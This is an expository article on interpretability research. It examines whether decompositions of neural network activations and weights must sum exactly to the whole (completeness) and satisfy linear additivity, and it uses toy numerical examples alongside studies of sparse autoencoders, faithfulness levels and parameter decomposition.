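# Completeness and linear additivity in the decomposition of neural representations

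## Representations, components and the two requirements

Completeness and linear additivity are two requirements on explanations that split a neural network's internal state into parts. A split is complete if its parts add up exactly to the whole state. It is linearly additive if, for any portion of the network's task, the parts relevant to that portion add up to what that portion requires. *Disentangling Primitive Representation Structures for Image Generation* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses both terms and treats them as properties of a faithful account of how a network produces a picture.

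Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks, often proceeds by reverse engineering. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists three steps in this process: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. When a test fails, either the hypothesis or the split may be at fault. Requirements on the split alone are therefore attractive, because researchers can check them before interpreting any of the parts.

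### The vector and the rest of the network

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The list a layer produces for a given input is that layer's activation vector, or representation, written f. In real networks, f has hundreds or thousands of entries.

Cutting the network at a layer splits it into two parts. The first turns the input into f, and the second, called the downstream map g, turns f into the output. In an image generator, g(f) is the finished picture, and in a classifier it is a list of probabilities, one for each class. If no connection bypasses the layer, g receives only f, so the input can affect the output only through that vector. This is why researchers put so much effort into decomposing f.

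In some architectures, the representation is already a sum. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from one word position to another. Each attention layer adds the outputs of its heads to a running vector called the residual stream. The starting vector and all later additions therefore form a decomposition with no error.

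These ready-made pieces are often unintelligible. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are no easier to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains a further problem with reading the residual stream vector entry by entry. If we multiply the vector by an invertible matrix and the weights that follow by the inverse, the network behaves exactly as before, although every entry has changed. The entries therefore have no special standing, and researchers have to look for other components.

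Researchers often use directions in activation space as the components. In this view, each feature of the input, such as "the text is in French", has a fixed direction, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Elhage and colleagues distinguish linearity, the claim that features correspond to directions, from decomposability, the claim that a person can understand each feature without knowing the values of the others. They call decomposability the more important of the two.

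Components usually describe a departure from a reference vector, the baseline f_0, which should carry no information about the input. Chen and colleagues use the average representation over all inputs as the baseline, rather than the more obvious choice of zero. Work by Wang and colleagues suggests a reason. When they switched off individual heads by setting their outputs to zero, the results were noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's average output as a constant, so they replaced the outputs with averages instead.

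They therefore had to choose which inputs to average over. Their task was to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, after an opening clause about Mary and John visiting a shop and the words "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". One name occurs twice in all such sentences, and the model uses this repetition. An average over these sentences would have preserved it, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. "No information" is thus relative to a set of inputs, because a fact that holds for all of them becomes part of the baseline and doesn't appear in any component.

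### Both requirements on a vector of three numbers

Suppose a tiny image generator draws a picture with a left half and a right half. For one picture its representation is f = (4, 2, 0), and the baseline is f_0 = (1, 1, 1). A researcher proposes three components:

- Δf_1 = (2, 0, 0), for the left half
- Δf_2 = (0, 0, −1), for the right half
- Δf_3 = (1, 1, 0), for both halves

Completeness means that f = f_0 + Σ Δf_k, where the sum runs over all components. It holds in this example: (1, 1, 1) + (2, 0, 0) + (0, 0, −1) + (1, 1, 0) = (4, 2, 0). If the sum were (3.9, 2, 0), the remainder would be (0.1, 0, 0) and the split would be approximate. Many models of representations include a term for such a remainder. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions plus a residual for noise and for structure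 that the features miss.

Linear additivity takes more setting up. Let S be any subset of the picture's parts: the left half, the right half, both or neither. The requirement is that, for every S,

f_0 + (the sum of all Δf_k relevant to S) = what S needs.

This has no definite meaning until "relevant" and "needs" are defined. Chen and colleagues use an OR rule for relevance, under which a component is relevant if at least one of its parts lies in S. The left half then gets f_0 + Δf_1 + Δf_3 = (4, 2, 1), and the right half gets f_0 + Δf_2 + Δf_3 = (2, 2, 0).

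"Needs" can be read as a claim about the representation or about the output. On the first reading, additivity presupposes a target vector for each S, found independently of the components, and the sum must equal that target. On the second, additivity requires only that g, applied to the sum, reproduce the part of the picture that S covers. Suppose g in the toy generator sets the brightness of the left half to the product of the first two entries, and the brightness of the right half to the second entry minus the third. The full vector (4, 2, 0) gives 8 and 2. The left-half vector (4, 2, 1) gives 8 and 1, which is correct on the left. The error on the right doesn't matter because S covers only the left half. The right-half vector (2, 2, 0) gives 4 and 2, which is correct on the right. So additivity of the output holds for this split.

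It would fail under an AND rule, which counts a component only if all its parts lie in S. The left half would lose the shared component and get (3, 1, 1), with a brightness of 3 where the picture has 8. Checking completeness would not reveal the difference, because both rules include all three components when S is the whole picture.

### What "faithful" can mean

The standard definition of faithfulness comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An interpretation is faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. To show how far these can differ, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would make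 better decisions with this tool because a sensible-looking explanation would signal a correct answer, but the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality.

Their definition doesn't specify what to compare the explanation with. For a representation split into components, it could be at least three things: the vector, its effect on the output, or the computation that leads from the vector to that effect.

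The toy generator shows how these differ. The vector (2, 4, 2) gives the same brightnesses as (4, 2, 0), 8 and 2, though the two vectors differ in every entry. Components that summed to (2, 4, 2) would reproduce the output but not the original vector. Or suppose someone explains the left half's brightness as the first entry plus the second plus 2. This gives the correct brightness of 8 for (4, 2, 0), but for (2, 2, 0) it gives 6, while the network gives 4. The explanation matches the output for (4, 2, 0) but misdescribes the computation, and the error shows only when someone tests a different vector.

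*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) describes this last contrast as one between behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, where their internal steps match as well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution, meaning a set of relevance scores, as faithful only if the scores predict the observed effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance. A good reconstruction of the vector is not enough to meet that standard, since it does not show which components have causal effects.

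Shi and colleagues study superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. They grade claims about a feature on a finer scale, with six levels.

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from the vector better than a specified guess made without it |
| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind reads the feature's value to within a stated tolerance |
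| L3, identification | The feature's own direction is recoverable, up to order, sign and scale |
| L4, functional substitution | Replacing the vector with its reconstruction preserves the behaviour of the rest of the network |
| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts internal and behavioural effects of changes that it was not fitted to |

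Levels L1 to L3 concern the vector, and L4 concerns the output. L5 adds a claim about the route by which the output changes, and only L6 covers the computation. According to the survey, the scale should not be treated as a chain of implications. For example, a decoder can read feature values accurately (L2) while the directions remain undetermined (L3), and a substitute that preserves behaviour (L4) need not reproduce the original computation (L6).

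Even at the low levels, whether a feature counts as "accessible" depends on the choice of decoder. In one of the survey's examples, a layer stores two on-off features as a single number, the value of one minus the value of the other. A decoder that reads a positive number as one feature and a negative number as the other recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare, but the best linear decoder never accounts for more than half of the variance of either.

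On this scale, completeness establishes L4 for the full sum, because replacing a vector with an identical one changes nothing downstream. It does not determine whether L3 or any level above L4 holds. Additivity of the output requires more than L4 because it concerns partial sums such as (4, 2, 1), which the network did not produce for the input in question, so it is already close to a claim about an intervention.

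Linear additivity also resembles an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in the literature and named the linearity assumption. It holds that some parts of the input matter more than others to the model's reasoning and that different parts contribute independently. Heat maps over words rely on this assumption, as do tests that erase the highest-scoring words and check whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg say in a footnote that they do not necessarily endorse it.

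The resemblance is partly misleading, because linear additivity is a weaker requirement than independence of the parts. In the toy example, the left half alone moves the representation away from the baseline by (3, 1, 0), and the right half alone moves it by (1, 1, −1). If the two contributions were independent, both halves together would move it by (4, 2, −1), but the actual move is (3, 1, −1). Each half's contribution includes the shared component Δf_3, so adding the two counts it twice. The parts are therefore not independent, but additivity over the components still holds for every subset because the decomposition includes an extra component that belongs to both halves.

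Jacovi and Goldberg also recommended treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than yes or no. An interpretation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, and some inputs will always reveal the difference. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explicitly adopts this graded view. Completeness fits the view awkwardly, because a decomposition either meets the condition or fails it. But completeness applies only to the sum of the components, and how well anyone understands the individual components remains a matter of degree.

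### Other uses of the word "completeness"

Researchers also use "completeness" for three properties that involve no exact sum:

- *A concept set that suffices for prediction.* Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of a classifier's accuracy above chance survives when the rest of the network has only the concept scores to work from. A small trained network translates the scores back into activations, so the concepts need not add up to anything.
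- *A circuit that leaves out no relevant part.* A circuit is a subset of a network's units that carries out a task. Wang and colleagues call it complete if circuit and full network still perform alike after a researcher disables the same units in both.
- *A dictionary that covers every concept of a kind.* Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, asked whether the features that a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that learns a dictionary of directions) had found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet included one for each member of a family, such as the boroughs of London.

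These properties don't always occur together, or with an exact sum. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, each concept is independently present with probability 1/2, and a model's output depends on whether an odd number of them are present. All the concepts together score 1 for completeness, but removing any one lowers the score to 0, however much of the vector the others still account for.

Wang and colleagues illustrate their completeness criterion with a network that runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which can do the job. A description that includes only one of them accounts for the behaviour but leaves out half of the mechanism. Their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small was similarly faithful but incomplete by their own standard. It achieved 87% of the full model's margin between the right name and the wrong one, which they count as faithfulness, in the sense of matching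 outputs. However, a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, compared with an original margin of 3.56.

The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all. They point out that a dictionary can represent something that has no feature of its own by combining broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. So a dictionary with gaps could still reconstruct a vector well.

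*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, groups several of these measurements under completeness, which it defines as how much of a behaviour the identified components account for. Its metrics include recovery of the model's loss, which concerns the output, and unexplained variance, which for a reconstructed activation concerns the vector. In the toy generator, a reconstruction that returned (2, 4, 2) for (4, 2, 0) would be perfect by the output measure and poor by the vector measure.

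## What an exact sum guarantees and what it allows

Many interpretability methods describe a representation vector by how far it extends along a few meaningful directions. The main argument for completeness is that the rest of the vector still passes to the downstream map g, and such a description leaves out its effects there.

The toy generator from the previous section, with f = (4, 2, 0) and a baseline of (1, 1, 1), shows what an incomplete description can get wrong. The generator multiplies the first two entries to get the left half's brightness and subtracts the third from the second to get the right half's. Suppose a researcher finds only the direction along the first entry and labels it "brightness of the left half". With the first entry at 4 and the others at their baseline values, the vector is (4, 1, 1), and the generator produces brightnesses of 4 and 0 instead of 8 and 2. The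 description misses the right half entirely. It also gets the left half wrong, because the omitted second entry multiplies the first. Raising the first entry from 1 to 4 adds 3 to the left half's brightness when the second entry is 1, but 6 when the second entry has its true value of 2.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) had a similar worry when they designed the method in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They wanted to separate two functions of a network, such as its handling of syntax and of meaning, and assigned everything else to a third group of dimensions. They argue that a representation always carries more than the two chosen functions, and that discarding the rest "would conflate compression with decomposition".

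When the baseline and the components sum exactly to f, no unlisted part of the vector can affect the output. There is also a guarantee about linear readouts. If a later part of the network computes a weighted sum of the entries of f, with weights w, then

w · f = w · f_0 + Σ w · Δf_k,

so each component makes a definite contribution, and the contributions add up to the total. The right half's brightness is a readout of this kind. With the three components from the previous section, the shared component contributes 1, the right-half component contributes 1, and the left-half component contributes nothing, which gives the correct brightness of 2. The left half's brightness is a product, and products don't generally divide up this way, a problem that a later section takes up.

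A shortfall means that an account is missing something, but eliminating the shortfall doesn't mean that anyone understands the missing part. Any list of vectors can be made complete by adding one vector equal to the remainder. The researcher above could add (0, 1, −1) as another component and label it "everything else". The split would then be complete, but the researcher would know nothing new.

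### How many splits pass

Splitting a vector with D entries into m components involves m × D numbers. Completeness imposes D equations, one for each entry, and leaves (m − 1) × D numbers free, so a researcher can choose all but one of the components at will and compute the last by subtraction. For ten components of a vector with 768 entries, the width of some small language models, 6,912 of the 7,680 numbers remain free. More inputs don't narrow the choice by themselves, since each adds D equations and m × D unknowns. Only a further rule can narrow it, such as one that ties the components for different inputs together.

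In the toy example, the components must sum to (3, 1, −1), the difference between f and the baseline. Splitting by coordinate gives (3, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1). A researcher could also draw two components at random, such as (0.7, −2.1, 5) and (−1.3, 0.4, 2.2), and add (3.6, 2.7, −8.2) as a third to make the sum exact. Using (3, 1, −1) as the only component also meets the requirement.

Components can be far larger than the vector they sum to. With a baseline of zero, (3, 4) = (100, 4) + (−97, 0) is a complete split, but the vector has length 5 and its components have lengths of about 100 and 97. A researcher who ranked components by size would report two large, opposing influences, although they may correspond to nothing in the network. Requiring the components to be perpendicular prevents this. By Pythagoras' theorem, their squared lengths then add up to the squared length of the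 vector, so no component can be longer than the vector itself. Infinitely many splits still meet this requirement, since rotating the coordinate axes gives new ones.

Researchers who have tried to formally define a good decomposition have run into the same difficulty. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* requires the parts of an explanation to compose to the whole, but treats this as a structural constraint that cannot separate good explanations from bad ones. It therefore prefers the shortest description among those that are faithful enough. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) divided classifiers into modules. They point out that requiring only agreement with the original network would admit near-copies of it, so they also require each module to be smaller than the original and to overlap little with the others. Requiring only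 that modules differ would not be enough either, because modules can differ from one another and still classify inputs incorrectly.

The coordinate split is easy to compute and is sometimes the right one. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) grant that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but object that it is needlessly long and that each neuron plays several unrelated roles, so the description "fails to carve the network at its joints". In a network with mostly zero weights, though, individual numbers can be meaningful. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that 12 to 31% of the weights in such a model have a single short description of what the model uses them for, though their result concerns weights rather than activations. A coordinate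 split sums exactly in both sparse and ordinary networks, so the exact sum can't be what makes the individual numbers readable.

Saha and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on 11 tasks from cognitive science, and then tried to separate two of the tasks: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two overlapping stimuli was stronger. Their method multiplies the representation h by an invertible matrix Q and divides the entries of the result into three blocks: one for each task and a residual block for everything else. Mapping each block back through the inverse of Q gives three components that sum exactly to h. Training adjusts Q until a linear readout of each task's block is enough to perform that task.

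To test a split, they set one task's block to zero while the network ran. A good split should lose that task and keep the other, whichever block they remove. They scored this on a scale that rewards selective damage and penalises collateral damage, for three kinds of split:

| Kind of split | Network with tanh units | Network with softplus units |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of individual units | 0.00 | 0.59 |
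| Rotation of the space | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| General invertible matrix | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Tanh and softplus are the functions the units apply to their inputs. Every split in the table is complete, so completeness can't account for the differences. Dividing the representation by units separates the tasks well in the softplus network but not at all in the tanh network.

Saha and colleagues also limited the condition number of Q, the ratio between the most and the least that Q stretches any vector. This limits cancellation, because no component can be longer than the original vector's length times the condition number. The condition number is 1 for a rotation and about 50 for a basis along the directions of (100, 4) and (−97, 0).

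### How the baseline changes the components

Completeness fixes the sum of the components only for a given baseline. In the toy generator, using the average representation (1, 1, 1) as the baseline leaves (3, 1, −1) to explain. A baseline of zero leaves (4, 2, 0), which splits by coordinate into (4, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0).

This changes the explanation of the right half's brightness of 2. The average representation would give a brightness of 0, and relative to that, half of the increase comes from the second entry, which is above average, and half from the third, which is below average. Relative to an all-zero vector, the second entry accounts for all of the brightness and the third contributes nothing. Both explanations are exact, but the first describes how this picture differs from a typical one, and the second describes how it differs from a vector that the generator may never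 produce.

The effect of changing the baseline is easy to calculate when a method computes its components with fixed linear maps. Suppose component k is P_k(f − f_0), where the matrices P_k sum to the identity matrix. Moving the baseline from f_0 to f_0′ adds the same vector, P_k(f_0 − f_0′), to component k for every input. The baseline therefore cancels out when a researcher compares component k between two pictures, but it can determine which component matters most for a single picture.

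### Decompositions that are exact by construction

Some networks come with a complete split, as the previous section noted for the residual stream of a transformer. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) writes out this split for CLIP, a model that maps pictures and texts into a shared space so that they can be compared. CLIP's image encoder cuts the picture into patches and adds one extra position, the class token, whose final vector represents the whole picture. That vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward layers at that position. Following a 2021 analysis by Elhage and colleagues, the paper further splits each attention layer's output into a sum over its heads. The CLIP model studied has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so the sum has 409 terms, made up of the starting vector, 384 head outputs and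 24 feed-forward outputs. CLIP then applies one more linear map to the vector, and later normalisation steps can complicate the sum, but both matter only for how the terms affect what follows.

The starting vector is the same for every picture, which makes it a natural baseline. A researcher who preferred to use the average representation as the baseline could subtract each term's average from that term and add all the averages to the starting vector. The sum would still be exact, but each head's vector would change.

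Here the architecture fixes the parts. Whether each head does one intelligible thing is an empirical question, and the evidence for CLIP is partly encouraging. Gentile and colleagues report that Gandelsman and colleagues had earlier matched the outputs of CLIP's heads across many images with short texts, and found heads that specialise in colours, numbers or geographic locations. But a label for a whole head is coarse and depends on the images in the sample.

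Gentile and colleagues therefore split the heads further, using only their weights. A head decides which positions to read from and then applies a matrix W to what it reads. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, writes that matrix as

W = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ,

where the u_i are perpendicular to one another, as are the v_i, and the σ_i are positive numbers in decreasing order. The head reads the input along each u_i and writes along the matching v_i, with a strength proportional to σ_i. Each head in this model has 64 such pairs, and their contributions sum exactly to the head's output. If no two σ_i are equal, the pairs are unique up to sign. Perpendicularity provides this uniqueness, and a network's own division of labour inside a head need not be perpendicular.

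The labels given to the vectors are approximations, so the exact sum does not extend to them. To label a vector v_i, Gentile and colleagues approximate it by a weighted combination of a few concepts from a large list, each represented by CLIP's vector for the corresponding text. Choosing only the closest text can mislead, because if the list has no exact match, a vector for "a red apple" might be labeled just "apple" or just "red". Their algorithm adds concepts one at a time. It scores each candidate by how well it matches the part of the vector not yet explained, plus a constant λ multiplied by its average similarity to the concepts already chosen. With λ at zero, only the fit to the vector counts, and raising λ makes the list more coherent but the fit less close. With λ at 0.3, the leading vector of one head received the labels "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors" and "scarlet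 reds", among others. These clearly have a common theme, but part of that coherence comes from λ rather than from the vector.

Murdoch and colleagues introduced contextual decomposition in 2018 and applied it to LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. The method splits each internal state into one part due to a chosen phrase and another part for everything else. At a linear step, the two parts pass through separately. At a nonlinear step, such as tanh(a + b), the researcher has to choose how much of the result to assign to a and how much to b.

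With a = b = 1, tanh(a + b) is 0.964. Adding a first assigns 0.762 to a and 0.202 to b, while adding b first reverses the shares. Averaging over both orders, as Murdoch and colleagues did, assigns 0.482 to each. All three divisions sum exactly to 0.964. Averaging is a sensible convention because it treats the inputs equally, but the network computes only a + b and its tanh.

### The same requirement on weights

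Related work splits a network's weights instead of its activations. Braun and colleagues trained a set of parameter components to meet three conditions. The components should sum to the original network's weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be simple. They called the first condition "faithfulness".

In one respect, an exact sum of weights is a much stronger condition than an exact sum of activations. If a weight matrix W equals Σ P_c, then Wx = Σ P_c x for every vector x, so one split of the weights gives a complete split of the layer's linear output for every input. Biases are the constants that a layer adds to its output. Braun and colleagues left them undivided as one component that is always active, so the bias serves as the baseline. They also stress that their condition is stricter than matching outputs, since different weights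 can produce the same behaviour.

The condition doesn't determine the components even in later versions of the method, which restrict the pieces to matrices of rank one. Each such piece is the product of a column and a row, like a term of the singular value decomposition. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has 2,359,296 entries, and if it has full rank, building it takes at least 768 pieces. Each piece has 3,839 independent numbers, so even the smallest possible set leaves 589,056 of these numbers undetermined. The researchers usually allow more pieces than the minimum, because a network may perform more distinct computations than a matrix has rows or columns.

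Something else therefore has to select the pieces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) does this by randomly scaling them down. For each input, a small auxiliary network assigns every piece an importance g between 0 and 1, and the piece is multiplied by a random number between g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from zero to full. Training rewards outputs that match those of the original network and penalises high importances. The reasoning is that if the network doesn't use a piece on some input, removing any fraction of it shouldn't matter.

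Randomly reducing the strength of the parts discourages the cancellation that an exact sum permits. In the split (100, 4) + (−97, 0), the parts sum to (3, 4) at full strength but to (51.2, 3.6) at strengths of 0.9 and 0.4. If the output depends on this vector, it stays stable only if both parts are marked as important, which increases the penalty.

This method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. Christensen and Riggs Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended it to a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier marker in a sequence and repeat the symbol after it. The pieces summed to the original weights with a mean squared error of 3 × 10⁻⁹, and substituting the important pieces for the weights barely changed the output. Attention patterns matched the original model's less well in the first layer (a divergence of 0.385) than in the second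 (0.002). A decomposition may therefore reproduce the weights and the output almost perfectly while the intermediate computation differs.

They also applied the method to GPT-2 small, using two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. They warn that when the sentences use only a small part of the model, training can use the idle pieces to form a new, smaller circuit that gives the right answers. Researchers would then be interpreting a computation that the original model never performed. To make this harder, they added tests that replace the weights in only a random selection of layers, so that a new circuit can't rely on the rest of the decomposed model. Suppressing pieces specific to one athlete in the original weights lowered the probability of the right sport and had little effect on the other sentence. The evidence for those particular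 pieces comes from this intervention rather than from the exact sum.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that an exact sum is too weak a requirement. In its example, each training input gets its own set of weights, chosen only to reproduce the network's output on that input. Each set is a component, important for its own input and no other. A final component, the weight-space version of "everything else", equals the original weights minus all the other components and is declared never important. The components sum exactly to the original weights, each input needs only one of them, and every output is correct. Yet the result is a lookup table that someone could construct without examining the network's internals.

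Their own method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also includes such a component. For each weight matrix, it adds the difference between the matrix and the sum of its rank-one pieces, which makes the total exact by definition. Training keeps this component from hiding important computation by pushing it to be small and always assigning it an importance of zero, so the network should work with any fraction of it removed. The lookup table fails this kind of test because reintroducing fractions of the components for other inputs changes the weights and therefore the output.

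Braun and colleagues used "faithfulness" to mean that the components sum to the network's parameters. The 2026 paper calls this "parameter-faithful" and reserves "mechanistically faithful" for decompositions in which any subset of components that includes the important ones is enough to compute the output.

Random strengths turned out not to be a strict enough test of this condition, because they can miss rare combinations that do great damage. The 2026 method therefore also runs an adversary, which adjusts the strengths of the unimportant pieces to make the output as wrong as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 rank-one pieces remained in use, of which the average position in a text needed 205. They measured how well the model predicted text with different selections switched on:

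| What remains of the weights | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the filler | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows when the model reached the same loss in its original training run. Late in training, small improvements take a lot of computation, so this measure magnifies small differences. Even so, the second row is relevant to the argument from omission. Although training had pushed the filler to be small and unimportant, leaving it out raised the loss by as much as undoing the last 18% of the original training run.

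The adversary did far more damage. It made the predictions diverge from the original model's by 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 40.2 after 320, altering only the filler and the pieces that the method had marked as less than fully important. Bushnaq and colleagues would like a more robust decomposition, but argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. If many circuits share the same neurons, each idle circuit adds a little noise to the output, and the noise mostly cancels. An adversary could ruin the output by removing only the circuits whose noise is negative, even if the decomposition were correct. Their evaluation limits this by making the adversary use the same settings across a whole batch of texts. They are unsure how much robustness is enough.

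A forum post of the same title, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, adds that adversarial tests seemed important for identifying which pieces mattered in particular predictions. The team takes this as a reason to doubt some of the subnetworks found by other methods.

Splitting weights doesn't entirely remove the problem of choosing a baseline, either. Bushnaq and colleagues count it as an advantage that they don't need to choose one in activation space, but they replace each removed piece with zero, which is also a reference point. Braun and colleagues justify this by treating a network whose weights are all zero as one that does nothing. This isn't quite true of attention. Christensen and Riggs Smith note that if a head loses all the weights that determine its attention pattern, it attends equally to every position and can still pass information along.

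The latest work in this line, *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), puts less emphasis on the sum of the weights. It ties each rank-one piece to a feature of the activations and requires the active pieces to approximately reproduce the weight matrix's output on real text, rather than sum to the matrix. Cao and colleagues tested the loss terms that the adversarial method uses for its parameters and ablations, found mixed or negative effects, and left them out.

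The comparison of the two methods used one matrix from each of three language models. Another language model, the judge, had to identify which of five texts activated a different piece from the other four, so guessing would score 0.20. With the new method, the judge scored 0.68 on GPT-2 small, 0.62 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.57 on Qwen-3-8B, compared with 0.37, 0.20 and 0.22 with the adversarial method. On Qwen-3-8B, removing pieces chosen to affect a particular feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces with the new method, and 0.9 times as selective with the adversarial method.

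The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, and two of the three models are far larger than the one for which Bushnaq and colleagues developed their method and reported readable pieces. Still, the results suggest that components can be readable and useful for editing without summing exactly to the model's weights. Without that requirement, however, training on real text does not push the components to account for weights that such text rarely uses. If an unusual input relies on those weights, the description may include nothing that corresponds to them.

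## Learned dictionaries and the part they leave over

Sparse autoencoders are designed to approximate a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The part they leave out is often called "dark matter". Researchers usually treat a small remainder as a sign of a good dictionary, so it matters what the remainder contains and how much they can infer about the components from its size.

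### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a collection of these auxiliary networks on the activations of the Qwen3 language models. Each one processes a representation f in four steps:

1. The encoder multiplies f by a matrix and adds constants, which gives one number for every direction in the dictionary. The dictionaries for the smallest model have about 16,000 or 65,000 directions.
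2. Each direction has a learned threshold. Numbers below the threshold become zero and the others stay as they are. The surviving numbers are the coefficients z_i, with a target of 80 or 160 per token (a word or part of a word).
3. The decoder multiplies each direction w_i by its coefficient, adds up the results and adds a fixed vector b.
4. Training compares this reconstruction with f. It minimises the squared distance between them plus a penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients.

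Many other dictionaries replace the thresholds with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. An older version penalises the sum of the coefficients instead of how many are nonzero.

The toy generator's vector f = (4, 2, 0) can illustrate the steps. With b = (1, 1, 1), there is (3, 1, −1) left to explain. Suppose the dictionary has four directions of length 1: (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, −0.8), (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). An encoder that measures how far (3, 1, −1) extends along each of them returns 3, 1.4, 0.2 and 1. TopK with k = 2 keeps the first two, so the reconstruction is

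(1, 1, 1) + 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 0.6, −0.8) = (4, 1.84, −0.12).

This misses f by (0, 0.16, 0.12). In general,

f = b + Σ z_i w_i + e,

where b serves as the baseline, each z_i w_i is a component and e is the remainder.

In the example, e has only 0.4% of the squared length of (3, 1, −1), yet the left half's brightness, the product of the first two entries, falls from 8 to 7.36, an error of 8%. Researchers therefore often measure the effect on the model's prediction loss as well as the variance explained. He and colleagues found that allowing more active coefficients barely changed the variance explained but generally brought the model's performance closer to the original.

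The example also shows that a remainder can come from the encoding procedure rather than the dictionary. The remainder e is exactly 0.2 times the third direction, which the dictionary contains but TopK discarded. Even with k fixed, a slower search can do better than a trained encoder. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, improved reconstructions without changing the dictionaries by using orthogonal matching pursuit. This procedure picks the direction that best matches the current remainder, refits the coefficients of all the directions chosen so far, and repeats until it has k directions.

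### The remainder as an error node

Counting e as one more component makes the sum exact, but only in form, like the "everything else" component in the previous section. Researchers can try to label each w_i by looking at the inputs that activate it, because w_i is the same vector for every input, whereas e is a different vector each time.

Circuit studies trace how features in early layers influence features in later layers and finally the output. If they dropped the remainder e at every layer, the traced network would diverge from the real one, so they keep it as an "error node", which affects later nodes but is itself unexplained. Shi and colleagues report that when Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes from a circuit in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), the circuit performed much worse.

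The survey also describes a measurement by Ameisen and colleagues (2025) on an 18-layer language model. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a sublayer's output from its input. They compared two sets of the same total size, one with separate features for each layer and one with features that could write to several layers. For each set, they calculated the share of influence from the input to the output that avoided every error node. This was 37% for the per-layer features and 61% for the cross-layer ones, so even in the better case, 39% of the influence passed through at least one unexplained vector.

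They also reported a "completeness score", the share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes. It measures single connections rather than whole paths, and it was nearly the same for per-layer features (0.78) and cross-layer features (0.80). Path length explains most of the gap in the whole-path shares, since the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer features and 2.3 with cross-layer features. If every step independently avoided an error node with probability 0.78 or 0.80, the shortfall would compound with each step, and about 40% and 60% of whole paths would avoid error nodes, close to the measured shares.

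In a related report, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied such graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that they gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing this figure with the others, because shares of prompts, of paths and of variance have different denominators.

### How large the remainder is

Templeton and colleagues reported that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the activation variance at each of three sizes, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

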